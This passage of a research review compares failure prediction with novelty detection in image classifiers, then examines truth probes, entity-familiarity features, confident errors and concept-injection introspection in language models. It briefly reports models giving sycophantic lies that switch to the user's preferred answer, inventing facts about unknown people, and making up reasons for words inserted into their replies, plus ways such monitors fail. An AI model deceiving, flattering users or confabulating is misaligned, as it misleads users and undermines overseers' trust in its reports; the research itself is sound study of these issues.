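LeVine and colleagues' detector depends on the overlap. It learns to lower its confidence on training images that the network gets wrong, and in effect treats novel images like those. They trained it on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of textures. After three passes through the training data, the network was 88% accurate on that data and the novelty AUROC was 96%. After eight passes, accuracy had risen to 98% and the AUROC had fallen to 8%, which is close to a perfectly reversed ranking. They attribute the drop to the network making too few mistakes for the detector to learn from.

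Krumpl and colleagues' results for GRAM show that the overlap is not universal. LeVine and colleagues' result holds for the detectors they tried, and probably for most that use the logits.

The overlap can also help set a threshold. Averly and Chao required each detector to accept 95% of the correctly classified familiar images, instead of the usual 95% of all familiar images. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so this allowed a stricter threshold, and all five detectors rejected more images of new classes. MSP improved the most and matched the newer methods, which fits Krumpl and colleagues' results for MSP.

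### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Larger comparisons have confirmed that different scores perform best on the two tests, and have made it clearer where novelty scores do better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on four image collections. They sorted the novel collections into near, middle and far by how much their CLIP features differed from those of the familiar images. Like Jaeger and colleagues, they compared novel images only with familiar ones that the network had classified correctly.

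Scores based on class probabilities, including MSP, were the best at finding errors on familiar images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. With novel images the winners changed:

| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Class probabilities | Class probabilities |
| Near novelty | Energy, maximum logit | No single family |
| Middle and far novelty | Mostly position of the features relative to classes and boundaries | Mostly how poorly a simplified model reconstructs the features |

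A user who expects new kinds of inputs has good reason to prefer a novelty score, but the best score to use depends on the network and on how new the inputs are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of the best scores from how tightly a network's features cluster by class. Their method worked when they fitted it to one convolutional network and applied it to another. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, its shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size.

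In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues found a similar dependence on distance when they used a novelty score to assist MSP. The score helped a great deal with very different images but only slightly with similar ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested error detection on familiar images only. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested it under covariate shift, where a novelty score might be expected to help because shifted images cause more errors. They took networks trained on ImageNet and measured how well existing scores ranked right answers above wrong ones on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and natural photographs that networks find hard. These are some of their failure AUROCs, averaged over 77 shifted test sets:

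| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| fDBD | 81.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| Energy | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Deep nearest neighbours | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |

On the first network, a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance does worse than guessing, so a user who trusted it would tend to keep wrong answers and discard right ones. It does reasonably well on the other two networks, though still worse than MSP. A poor result on one network is therefore weak evidence against feature scores in general.

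The best novelty score in the table is fDBD, which measures how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes. This distance roughly measures how close the network came to choosing another class, which is information that failure prediction needs and most novelty scores discard. A score's original purpose therefore matters less than what it measures. On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, fDBD even beat MSP at ranking errors, by 80.1% to 79.2% and by 80.0% to 78.7%.

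Shin and Kim also found that a feature score can contain useful information about errors even when it ranks them badly by itself. MSP already contains most of what feature distances reveal about errors, but it does not capture whether the input is typical of the predicted class in the directions that separate the classes least. Adding this information to MSP gave small but very consistent gains, which were largest where MSP was weakest. The addition cannot help when an input is typical of the wrong class in every respect.

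### Medical images

The difference between the two tests matters particularly in hospitals, where a new scanner changes every image without changing any diagnosis. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 novelty detectors on 14 medical datasets covering tissue slides, keyhole surgery and brain scans. The detectors that do best on everyday photographs were generally not the best for medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD, but that no score beat MSP across all sources of failure on a separate medical benchmark that counted actual failures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) similarly cites a medical benchmark in which no single score dominated under shift.

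Unlike Averly and Chao, Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag covariate shift, such as when smoke from heated tissue obscures a surgical video but the instruments in view are the same. They argue that medical training data is often too scarce to count on a network to cope with changed conditions. Flagging the shift is a sensible precaution when nobody has measured the network's accuracy under it. Once somebody has, flagging every smoky frame wastes the ones the network classifies correctly.

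Gutbrod and colleagues also base their categories partly on how well the classifier is likely to perform. CT scans of the same patients keep the same labels as the MRI scans used in training, which would normally make them a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues group them with the novel images instead, because the change is large enough to make unreliable answers likely.

Uncertainty can detect novelty very well in a favourable setting. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* describes a network that outlines organs on MRI scans of prostate cancer patients. The researchers ran the network repeatedly on each scan with random units switched off, measured how much the runs disagreed at each point, and averaged this over the scan. The average separated familiar from novel scans completely. To find errors, they propose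 using the uncertainty at each point of a familiar scan instead, because the network can still draw an organ boundary in the wrong place on such a scan.

Even if a detector completely separates one set of novel scans, that is little evidence of how many bad outlines it would catch in a hospital. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* reports that most medical work on novelty defines it by disease, scanner or artificial damage, and rarely checks whether detectors find a model's actual failures. It checked this for a model already in use, on scans from 73 sites in eight countries. The study also exposed a practical reason why researchers prefer the novelty test. Setting a threshold for failures requires examples of them from the hospitals concerned, and a good model produces few. Someone has to find them by hand, and may have to start again whenever the model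 is updated.

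## Can one monitor do both jobs?

A single score can be ideal for both tasks if no novel input can be mistaken for a familiar one. It would rank familiar inputs by the probability that the answer is right and put all novel inputs below them. If the two kinds of input overlap, the best scores for the two tasks usually rank familiar inputs differently, so no single score can be ideal for both.

The limit applies to perfect scores, and real scores are far from perfect, so a method could still improve on today's results at both tasks. Researchers have tried training the network differently, merging two scores into one, and keeping two scores with a threshold for each.

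### Better training

Zhu and colleagues, who measured how much novelty methods harm failure prediction, also looked for training that would help with both tasks. They conjectured that ending training at a flat minimum of the loss, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, would widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. They reasoned that a correct answer survives such changes only if the network scores it well above the next most likely answer.

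Their method, FMFP, combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights θ that work well even after the worst small change ε:

minimise over θ: [the largest loss at θ + ε, for any ε of length at most ρ]

At each training step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights that the network passes through late in training.

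To explain why this should help both tasks, Zhu and colleagues cite a bound from learning theory. Under this bound, a network's expected error on new data is at most the sum of its training loss, the amount by which random changes to the weights raise that loss, and a term that shrinks as training data grows. They infer that a flatter network is closer to the ideal classifier, and that its MSP and energy score are each closer to the optimal rule for their task. The inference is loose because the bound concerns the error rate on familiar data, not how the network ranks its mistakes or responds to novel inputs.

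The failure prediction results are still strong. AURC improved on all three networks and both datasets. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, failure AUROC rose from 84.9% to 87.4% and accuracy from 73.3% to 75.6%. In the last phase of ordinary training, failure AUROC fell while accuracy was rising, and flat minima largely prevented this drop.

The results for novelty are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the novelty AUROC of MSP rose by three to four points on every network. On CIFAR-100, it fell on two of the three:

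| Novelty AUROC, CIFAR-100 | MSP, ordinary training | MSP, flat minima | Energy, ordinary training | Energy, flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 74.21% | 72.92% | 76.43% | 80.22% |
| WRN-28-10 | 77.96% | 81.54% | 79.89% | 88.46% |
| DenseNet | 76.79% | 71.30% | 80.87% | 79.81% |

To get most of the gains on CIFAR-100, a user therefore has to run two monitors on the same network, ranking errors by MSP and detecting novelty with the energy score. On DenseNet, even the energy score did slightly worse than with ordinary training.

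OpenMix, another method from the same group, uses outlier images to improve failure prediction. It trains the network on blends of familiar and outlier images, and splits the label between the familiar class and an extra "reject" class in the same proportions. Outlier exposure had lowered failure AUROC on CIFAR-100, but OpenMix raised it on all three networks, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. So whether outlier images harm failure prediction depends on what the network learns to do with them.

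*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) blames overconfidence on unusual training pictures whose labels fit them badly. Its example is a figure with a horse's head and a human body, labelled "horse". Ordinary training pushes the network towards certainty about such a picture. Typicalness-Aware Learning (TAL) first gives each training picture a typicalness τ between 0 and 1, by comparing the mean and variance of its features with those of pictures that the network has recently classified correctly. It then trains on a mixture of two losses:

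loss = τ × [loss with the logits rescaled to length *T*] + (1 − τ) × [ordinary loss]

The length *T* runs from 10 for the most typical pictures to 100 for the least typical. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.2 when the logits have length 1. At length 10, the lead is 2 and the correct class has a probability of 88% in a two-class problem, so training can still reduce the loss by improving the direction of the logits. At length 100, the lead is 20 and the loss is almost zero, so an atypical picture has little further influence on the direction. After training, the monitor scores only the direction of the logits.

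The same paper compared several methods on CIFAR-100, using pictures of house numbers as the novel ones. Its joint AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from the cases a user would want to reject, both mistakes on familiar pictures and all novel pictures.

| Training | ResNet110: failure | Novelty | Joint | WRNet: failure | Novelty | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 84.07 | 74.55 | 84.00 | 87.47 | 79.41 | 87.23 |
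| LogitNorm | 79.71 | 83.35 | 87.80 | 82.68 | 89.10 | 92.03 |
| OpenMix | 85.25 | 69.27 | 80.25 | 88.73 | 81.16 | 88.59 |
| FMFP | 87.15 | 74.98 | 84.86 | 89.50 | 81.42 | 88.89 |
| TAL | 85.36 | 80.28 | 87.89 | 88.41 | 81.29 | 89.22 |
| TAL with FMFP | 85.51 | 81.59 | 88.48 | 88.40 | 85.31 | 91.05 |

TAL beat ordinary training with MSP at both tasks on both networks and on a DenseNet, which is good evidence that much of the conflict comes from the methods. OpenMix improved failure prediction on all three networks but lowered novelty AUROC on ResNet110 and DenseNet, so a method built for failure prediction can also harm novelty detection. Adding FMFP to TAL improved novelty detection, but the combination was worse at failure prediction than FMFP alone.

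A monitor can get an excellent joint score even if it is poor at finding the network's mistakes on familiar pictures. The test contained as many novel pictures as familiar ones, and the network got about 77% of the familiar ones right, so roughly four in five of the cases to reject were novel. On WRNet, LogitNorm has the best joint result but the worst failure AUROC.

The clearest success so far is SURE+, a training recipe that Li and colleagues describe in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. Its predecessor, SURE, was designed for failure prediction and showed the usual conflict between the two jobs. On CIFAR-100 it cut the AURC of MSP from 0.062 to 0.045, but its novelty AUROC for very different pictures fell from 79.3% to 74.2%. SURE+ keeps SURE's search for flat minima and averaging of weights, drops two other components, and adds a step that mixes training pictures with pictures of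 textures while keeping the original label. With MSP as the only score for both jobs, AURC fell further, to 0.039, and novelty AUROC rose to 83.0%.

Most of the gain in novelty detection came from the texture step. Without it, the recipe reached only 77.2%, still below ordinary training, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding for flat minima on CIFAR-100. One of the four novel collections consisted of textures, so some of the gain may be specific to textures. But SURE+ also improved both failure prediction and novelty detection on ImageNet, with a large transformer and different novel collections, though one of these also contained textures.

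### One combined score

Better training changes the network, but a user can also combine scores from an existing one. Narasimhan and colleagues start with the rule that would be best if all the probabilities were known. They give a weight to each kind of mistake: *c*_in for rejecting a familiar input, *c*_out for accepting a novel one, and the remaining 1 − *c*_in − *c*_out for accepting a wrong answer to a familiar one. For inputs around *x*, the two options then cost

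accepting: (1 − *c*_in − *c*_out) × p(*x*|familiar) × [1 − max P(class | *x*)] + *c*_out × p(*x*|novel)

rejecting: *c*_in × p(*x*|familiar)

Dividing both by p(*x*|familiar) gives the rule. Reject *x* when

(1 − *c*_in − *c*_out) × [1 − max P(class | *x*)] + *c*_out × p(*x*|novel) / p(*x*|familiar) > *c*_in

The first term contains the probability of error from Chow's rule, and the second contains the density ratio turned upside down.

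In the example of two classes on a line, with novel inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10, suppose *c*_in and *c*_out are both 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for accepted errors. The rule then rejects inputs within 0.52 of zero or more than 3.66 from it. It catches 74% of the errors and 69% of the novel inputs, more of each than Chow's rule or the density-ratio rule caught alone. But it also rejects 11% of familiar inputs, more than twice as many as either of those rules.

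A plug-in rule replaces the unknown quantities with estimates. MSP takes the place of the top class probability, and a novelty score *s*(*x*) takes the place of p(*x*|familiar) / p(*x*|novel), so the rule rejects *x* when

(1 − *c*_in − *c*_out) × (1 − MSP) + *c*_out / *s*(*x*) > *c*_in

The weak point is *s*(*x*), because novelty AUROC depends only on how a score orders inputs, while a sum depends on the score's actual values. For example, if *s*(*x*) is the overall size of the features, an input with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to be familiar.

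SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, multiplies instead of adding. With MSP as the main score and *s*(*x*) as the second, it is

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × [1 + exp(−*b* × (*s*(*x*) − *a*))]

A higher score means a more trustworthy answer. Usually *a* is three standard deviations below the average of *s* on familiar data, and *b* is one divided by that standard deviation. For a typical familiar input the bracket is 1.05, so SIRC ranks such inputs almost exactly as MSP does. For an input six standard deviations below average, the bracket is about 21. If the cat-dog classifier labels an airplane that far below average with an MSP of 0.99, the airplane scores −0.21, the same as a typical familiar photograph with an MSP of 0.80.

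This design protects failure prediction, but it can't correct extreme confidence. If the airplane's MSP is 0.9999, its score is only −0.002, which is still better than the score of an ordinary photograph with an MSP of 0.99. The additive rule doesn't have this limitation, because its second term doesn't shrink as confidence rises.

In practice, neither method has gained much. Li and colleagues tested them on mixtures of familiar and novel pictures, and counted every accepted novel picture as an error. They distinguished near novelty, such as CIFAR-10 classes shown to a CIFAR-100 network, from far novelty, such as handwritten digits. These are some of the AURCs, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

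| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| SIRC, MSP with feature size | 199.2 | 355.0 | 244.9 | 102.5 |
| Plug-in, feature size | 202.6 | 368.1 | 244.5 | 102.0 |
| Plug-in, feature residual | 199.3 | 357.4 | 245.5 | 102.6 |

The feature residual measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of the training features. On CIFAR-100, SIRC and the plug-in rule with the residual helped a little, but on ImageNet every combination did slightly worse than MSP. The optimal formula adds two quantities, and the available estimates of the second are poor.

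### Two scores, two thresholds

Li and colleagues argue that using a single number makes the joint task needlessly hard. They propose accepting an answer only if a novelty score reaches one threshold and a failure score, usually MSP, reaches another. If all the probabilities were known, this method could never beat the weighted sum. It would do equally well in the example on a line, where one threshold could reject the inputs near 0 and the other those beyond 3.66. When the probabilities are poorly estimated, separate thresholds have the advantage that the two scores don't need a common scale.

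To evaluate such pairs, Li and colleagues extend two standard measures. For any pair of thresholds, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the number of those inputs divided by the number of all familiar inputs. Their first measure is

DS-F1 = the largest value of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) over all pairs of thresholds

where DS stands for double scoring. Their second, DS-AURC, takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, and averages these risks. Coverage here means the share of familiar inputs accepted, and accepted novel inputs count as errors.

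The gains were small for near novelty and larger for far novelty. This table gives DS-AURC, again multiplied by 1,000, with whichever second score worked best:

| Test | MSP alone | MSP with the best second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 202.4 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| ImageNet, far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 21% |

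GRAM was the best second score for far novelty on CIFAR-100, even though it had the worst AURC of any score when used alone. It was also worse than MSP at plain novelty detection on the same images, with an AUROC of 71% compared with 79%. A second score can evidently help even if it performs poorly alone, as long as it catches cases the first one misses.

However, two scores can never do worse than one on these measures. Setting one threshold so low that everything passes turns the pair back into a single score, so the search over pairs of thresholds always includes every single-score result. Even a second score made of random numbers could bring a small improvement, because the thresholds are chosen on the same test pictures used to report the results. Li and colleagues prove that adding a score never worsens the result and present this as a guarantee, but it also makes a better DS-F1 or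 DS-AURC weak evidence that a second score would help in use.

A result in one of the paper's tables contradicts the guarantee. With MSP as the novelty score and a feature-based score called ViM as the failure score, DS-AURC on near novelty is 673, far worse than the 203 for MSP alone. Swapping the two roles gives 198. The definition of DS-AURC treats the two scores identically, so the difference must come from how the program computed the results.

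It is fairer to fix the thresholds before the test. Li and colleagues chose theirs using held-out CIFAR-100 pictures mixed with CIFAR-10, then applied them unchanged to CIFAR-100 test pictures mixed with handwritten digits. They used MSP as the failure score and ReAct as the novelty score.

| Monitor | F1, thresholds fixed in advance | F1, best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
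| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair of scores still did best, beating ReAct by 1.1 points. But the pair lost 5.9 points because its thresholds suited a different kind of novelty, so the choice of thresholds mattered far more than the number of scores. The pair's best MSP threshold was 0.93 on the first mixture and 0.37 on the second. The 1.1-point advantage is only suggestive because it comes from a single experiment with one network design and one pair of scores.

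### When a second signal is redundant

A second score could measure how much the model's answer changes when the picture is altered slightly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested this with six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score gives equal weight to how often the label stays the same and how little the top probability changes. On unaltered test data, the score was worse than MSP at finding errors in every family of models. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, its failure AUROC was 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for MSP, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

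The paper explains this with a short proof. For the answer to change, the lead of the top logit over some rival must disappear, whether the top logit falls, the rival rises or both. If the logits as a whole move a distance *d*, the lead can shrink by at most √2 × *d*, so

the answer can change only if lead ≤ √2 × *d*

With logits of 3 for dog and 1 for cat, the lead is 2, and the logits must move at least 1.41 for the two to tie. The network's output already contains the lead, so consistency can add information only if, among answers with the same lead, the logits of wrong answers move further than those of right ones. Among answers with similar leads, the distance separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

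Consistency did help when something had corrupted the confidence itself. On pictures with added noise, a score based on blurring alone found errors with an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the lead. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise. The consistency score also had an AUROC of 83% for separating clean pictures from ones an attacker had subtly altered, compared with 37% for MSP. But improving the combined score under noise required labelled examples of similar noise. The gain almost vanished when the combination was fitted to other kinds of corruption and tested on noise.

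The full consistency score was worse than MSP at detecting ordinary novelty on both collections. A version using only the noise operator beat MSP on house numbers, by 91% to 89%, but not on CIFAR-100 classes. A two-part monitor therefore needs a second part that detects something the first cannot, and which signal does this depends on what has gone wrong.

SURE+ and TAL are good evidence that one system can both predict failures and detect novelty better than an ordinary network with MSP. The two aims remain separate, however. The best joint rule adds a probability of error to a density ratio, and if novel inputs become rarer, the density ratio should count for less while the probability of error stays the same. A user who sees only the total can't tell how much each term contributed, and the same problem would arise for a reality monitor that had to judge both.

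## Does the same split appear in language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no fixed list of classes, it can word the same answer in many ways, and its training data is so vast that few users can tell whether a question resembles it. Failure prediction means the same thing as before, but novelty detection now means detecting that a name or topic is unfamiliar. A source judgement is about whether a word or an internal state came from the user's text, the model itself, or outside interference.

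MSP, the baseline for image classifiers, transfers badly to language models. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested a version that uses the probability of the first token on three models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its failure AUROC was 50% on Gemma 4, 52% on Qwen3.5 and 58% on Magistral 1.1. The first token only begins the reasoning, long before the model reaches an answer. Ranking answers by length alone, shortest first, gave 68% to 70%, because reasoning that ends in a wrong answer tends to be longer.

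### Probes for truth

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state *h*, which corresponds to an image network's features. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these states, using statements or answers they have already marked as right or wrong. A linear probe learns one weight per number, plus a constant *b*:

P(right | *h*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))]

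where *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the numbers. A mass-mean probe is simpler still. It takes the average state for right answers, subtracts the average for wrong ones, and scores a new state by how far it lies in that direction.

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that such directions separate true statements from false ones and carry over to new collections of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a decoder that uses only the wording. When trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on "smaller than" statements, this decoder got every answer wrong, because the number words that make the first kind of statement true make the second kind false. The published probe on a 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, so it had probably learned much the same pattern. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 55%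 of the time, barely better than guessing.

Negation causes a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. But when the statements contained "not", probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0%, and only probes on the middle layers worked for both forms. One explanation is that the early layers represent which words usually go together. "Paris is not in France" would then get a high score because Paris and France are a familiar pair.

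Braun and colleagues measured the same problem on recent models and harder questions. They trained each probe on 256 marked answers from one of four benchmarks, used another 256 to choose its settings, and then applied it unchanged to the other three. The table gives failure AUROC:

| Model | Linear probe, same benchmark | Linear probe, other benchmarks | Mass-mean probe, other benchmarks | Length alone |
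|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 81.0% | 64.9% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 79.2% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| Magistral 1.1 | 75.4% | 61.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% |

The linear probe does worse than a simple token count on an unfamiliar benchmark. It does capture more than length on its own benchmark, where its AUROC was still 72% to 77% among answers of similar length. The mass-mean probe transfers better, perhaps because it is less prone to overfitting 256 answers.

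Braun and colleagues also built a score that needs no marked answers. They took words that express doubt or certainty, found the directions in the hidden state that make the model more likely to produce them, and measured how far the state at the end of the reasoning pointed towards doubt. They multiplied this by the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities. The resulting score had an AUROC of 73% on Gemma 4, 74% on Qwen3.5 and 66% on Magistral. Pushing the hidden state in the doubtful directions made a model hesitate over simple questions, which suggests these directions influence what it writes.

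A good score on a single benchmark can come from a cue unrelated to truth. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied RAGTruth, a collection of answers that should rest on a supplied document. Llama-2 7B made things up in 86% of answers that turned structured data into prose, but in about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged every data-to-prose answer, regardless of its content, had an AUROC of 71%. The leading detector, which used the model's internal activity, had an AUROC of 73% to 75%. Most detectors trained on RAGTruth did little better than guessing when tested on another collection, SQuAD.

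Models may still have a general representation of truth despite these failures. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks tend to point in unrelated directions, and took this as evidence against a general representation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a probe trained on one task may miss a general direction that exists. Their probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but had an AUROC of only about 55% on sycophantic lies, where the model had replaced its original answer with the one the user preferred. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

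*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar gain from mixed training. Probes trained on one set of questions about common misconceptions had an AUROC of 39% to 66% on other question sets. Adding other sets to the training data raised this by 23 to 42 points in the paper's examples from three instruction-tuned models. The older GPT-2 models gained almost nothing.

Even if a general direction exists, the model may not use it. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the model's state along the general direction slightly lowered its preference for correct answers, whereas pushing along narrower directions raised it. A reality monitor has to influence what the system believes, so a signal that only an outside probe reads would not count as one.

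Predicting a model's errors does not require access to that model either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of a separate model that read the document and the finished answer. This is closer to checking another model's work than to self-monitoring. On RAGTruth, the probes had an AUROC of 88% to 89%. Unlike the detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues criticised, they also did well within each kind of task, at 77% to 88%.

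### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of small language models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature they calculated

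separation = [share of known names on which it is active] − [share of unknown names on which it is active]

and kept the features that worked for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another, which marked unknown entities, was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men". As a check, they tried 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were active more often on those too.

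These features affect what the model does. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question, including one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the entity.

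Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors, comparing a chat model's right and wrong answers to questions it had not refused. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 73%. It was also active in ordinary text on phrases such as a fire's cause remaining "under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general.

The familiarity and error features came from different labels and positions in the prompt, so they don't prove that the model has two mechanisms. The labels are also more closely related than in image research, where an airplane is novel to a cat-dog classifier whatever the classifier answers. Here, an entity is "unknown" only because the model's answers about it were wrong.

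Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a familiarity signal can cause an error. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, because a group of features that is active from the start leads it to write that it lacks the information. When a question names someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default and the model answers. These features stay inactive for the invented name Michael Batkin, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

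The same thing can happen without interference. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible false answer. In the image experiments, a detector that accepted a familiar mistake only failed to catch it, but here accepting the name as familiar allows the model to make the mistake. The signal controls whether a representation leads to an assertion, much as a reality monitor would control whether a perception leads to a belief, but it responds to familiarity rather than reliability.

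### Confident errors about familiar facts

Models also give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked Mistral, Llama and Gemma models factual questions directly and kept the questions that a model consistently got right. They then put the same questions in other, equally harmless prompts and collected the wrong answers. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found a similar range, 10% to 40%, as well as many correct answers given with low certainty.

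Simhi and colleagues sort errors by whether the model has the right answer stored and whether it is certain of the wrong one. An ideal familiarity signal and an ideal reading of the model's confidence would catch different cells of the resulting table:

| Right answer stored? | Certain of the wrong one? | Name of the error | What could flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Certainty misalignment | Neither |
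| Yes | No | Hesitation | Low confidence |
| No | Yes | Uninformed guess | Unfamiliar topic |
| No | No | Informed hedging | Either |

It is hard to establish whether a model has an answer stored, so Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting of errors by altering hidden states in a direction meant to improve accuracy. This can only help if the model has the right answer stored. The change corrected up to 22% of errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, and less than 8% on the others. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

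Existing methods for reducing false answers did disproportionately badly on cases of certainty misalignment. A probe trained specifically on these cases beat them by 1 to 5 percentage points. The gain is small, but the hidden states probably contain some information about these errors that the output probabilities lack.

### Detecting an injected concept

Familiarity and correctness both concern what a representation is about. To test whether a model can tell where a representation came from, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted representations in Claude models, a method called concept injection. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's hidden state as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average state for other words. The difference is a vector *v* that stands for bread. While the model answered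 a different question, Lindsey added the vector to its hidden state at one layer:

new state = *h* + *α* × *v*

where *α* sets the strength. The question explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. Otherwise it could have noticed the injection just by reading its own output.

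Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is clearly below 20%. The same injections did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the difference. Some versions of the models trained to avoid refusals had many false alarms, and models without any such later training did no better than chance.

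The success rate drops without the explanation. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the concept after only 2 of 50 injections.

Another experiment comes closer to separating perception from imagery. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best. The models could therefore keep the sentence they had read separate from the injected concept, which had not overwritten it.

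Lindsey also asked Claude what word came to mind, replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the states that preceded the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the reply, had less effect. This is a source judgement in the strict sense, since the model uses earlier internal states to decide whether it caused a word, but an injected state can make that judgement wrong.

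Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model and found substantial detection, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. But the models often named the wrong concept, frequently guessing "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which additional training raised detection to 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, again without false alarms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such training may install a special-purpose detector, and so reveals little about what the model could do before training.

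A deeper objection from the same paper is that the model may be sensitive only to irregularity. An injected concept is out of place, and a network could react to that and report it without representing anything about its own states. This would be novelty detection applied to hidden states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence for this view. Models that detected injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text, which a mechanism for judging source should be able to do.

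But irregularity can't be the whole explanation. Random vectors are at least as irregular as a vector for the concept of bread, yet Lindsey had to make them much stronger before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Perhaps the network reacts only to irregularities that its later layers can interpret.

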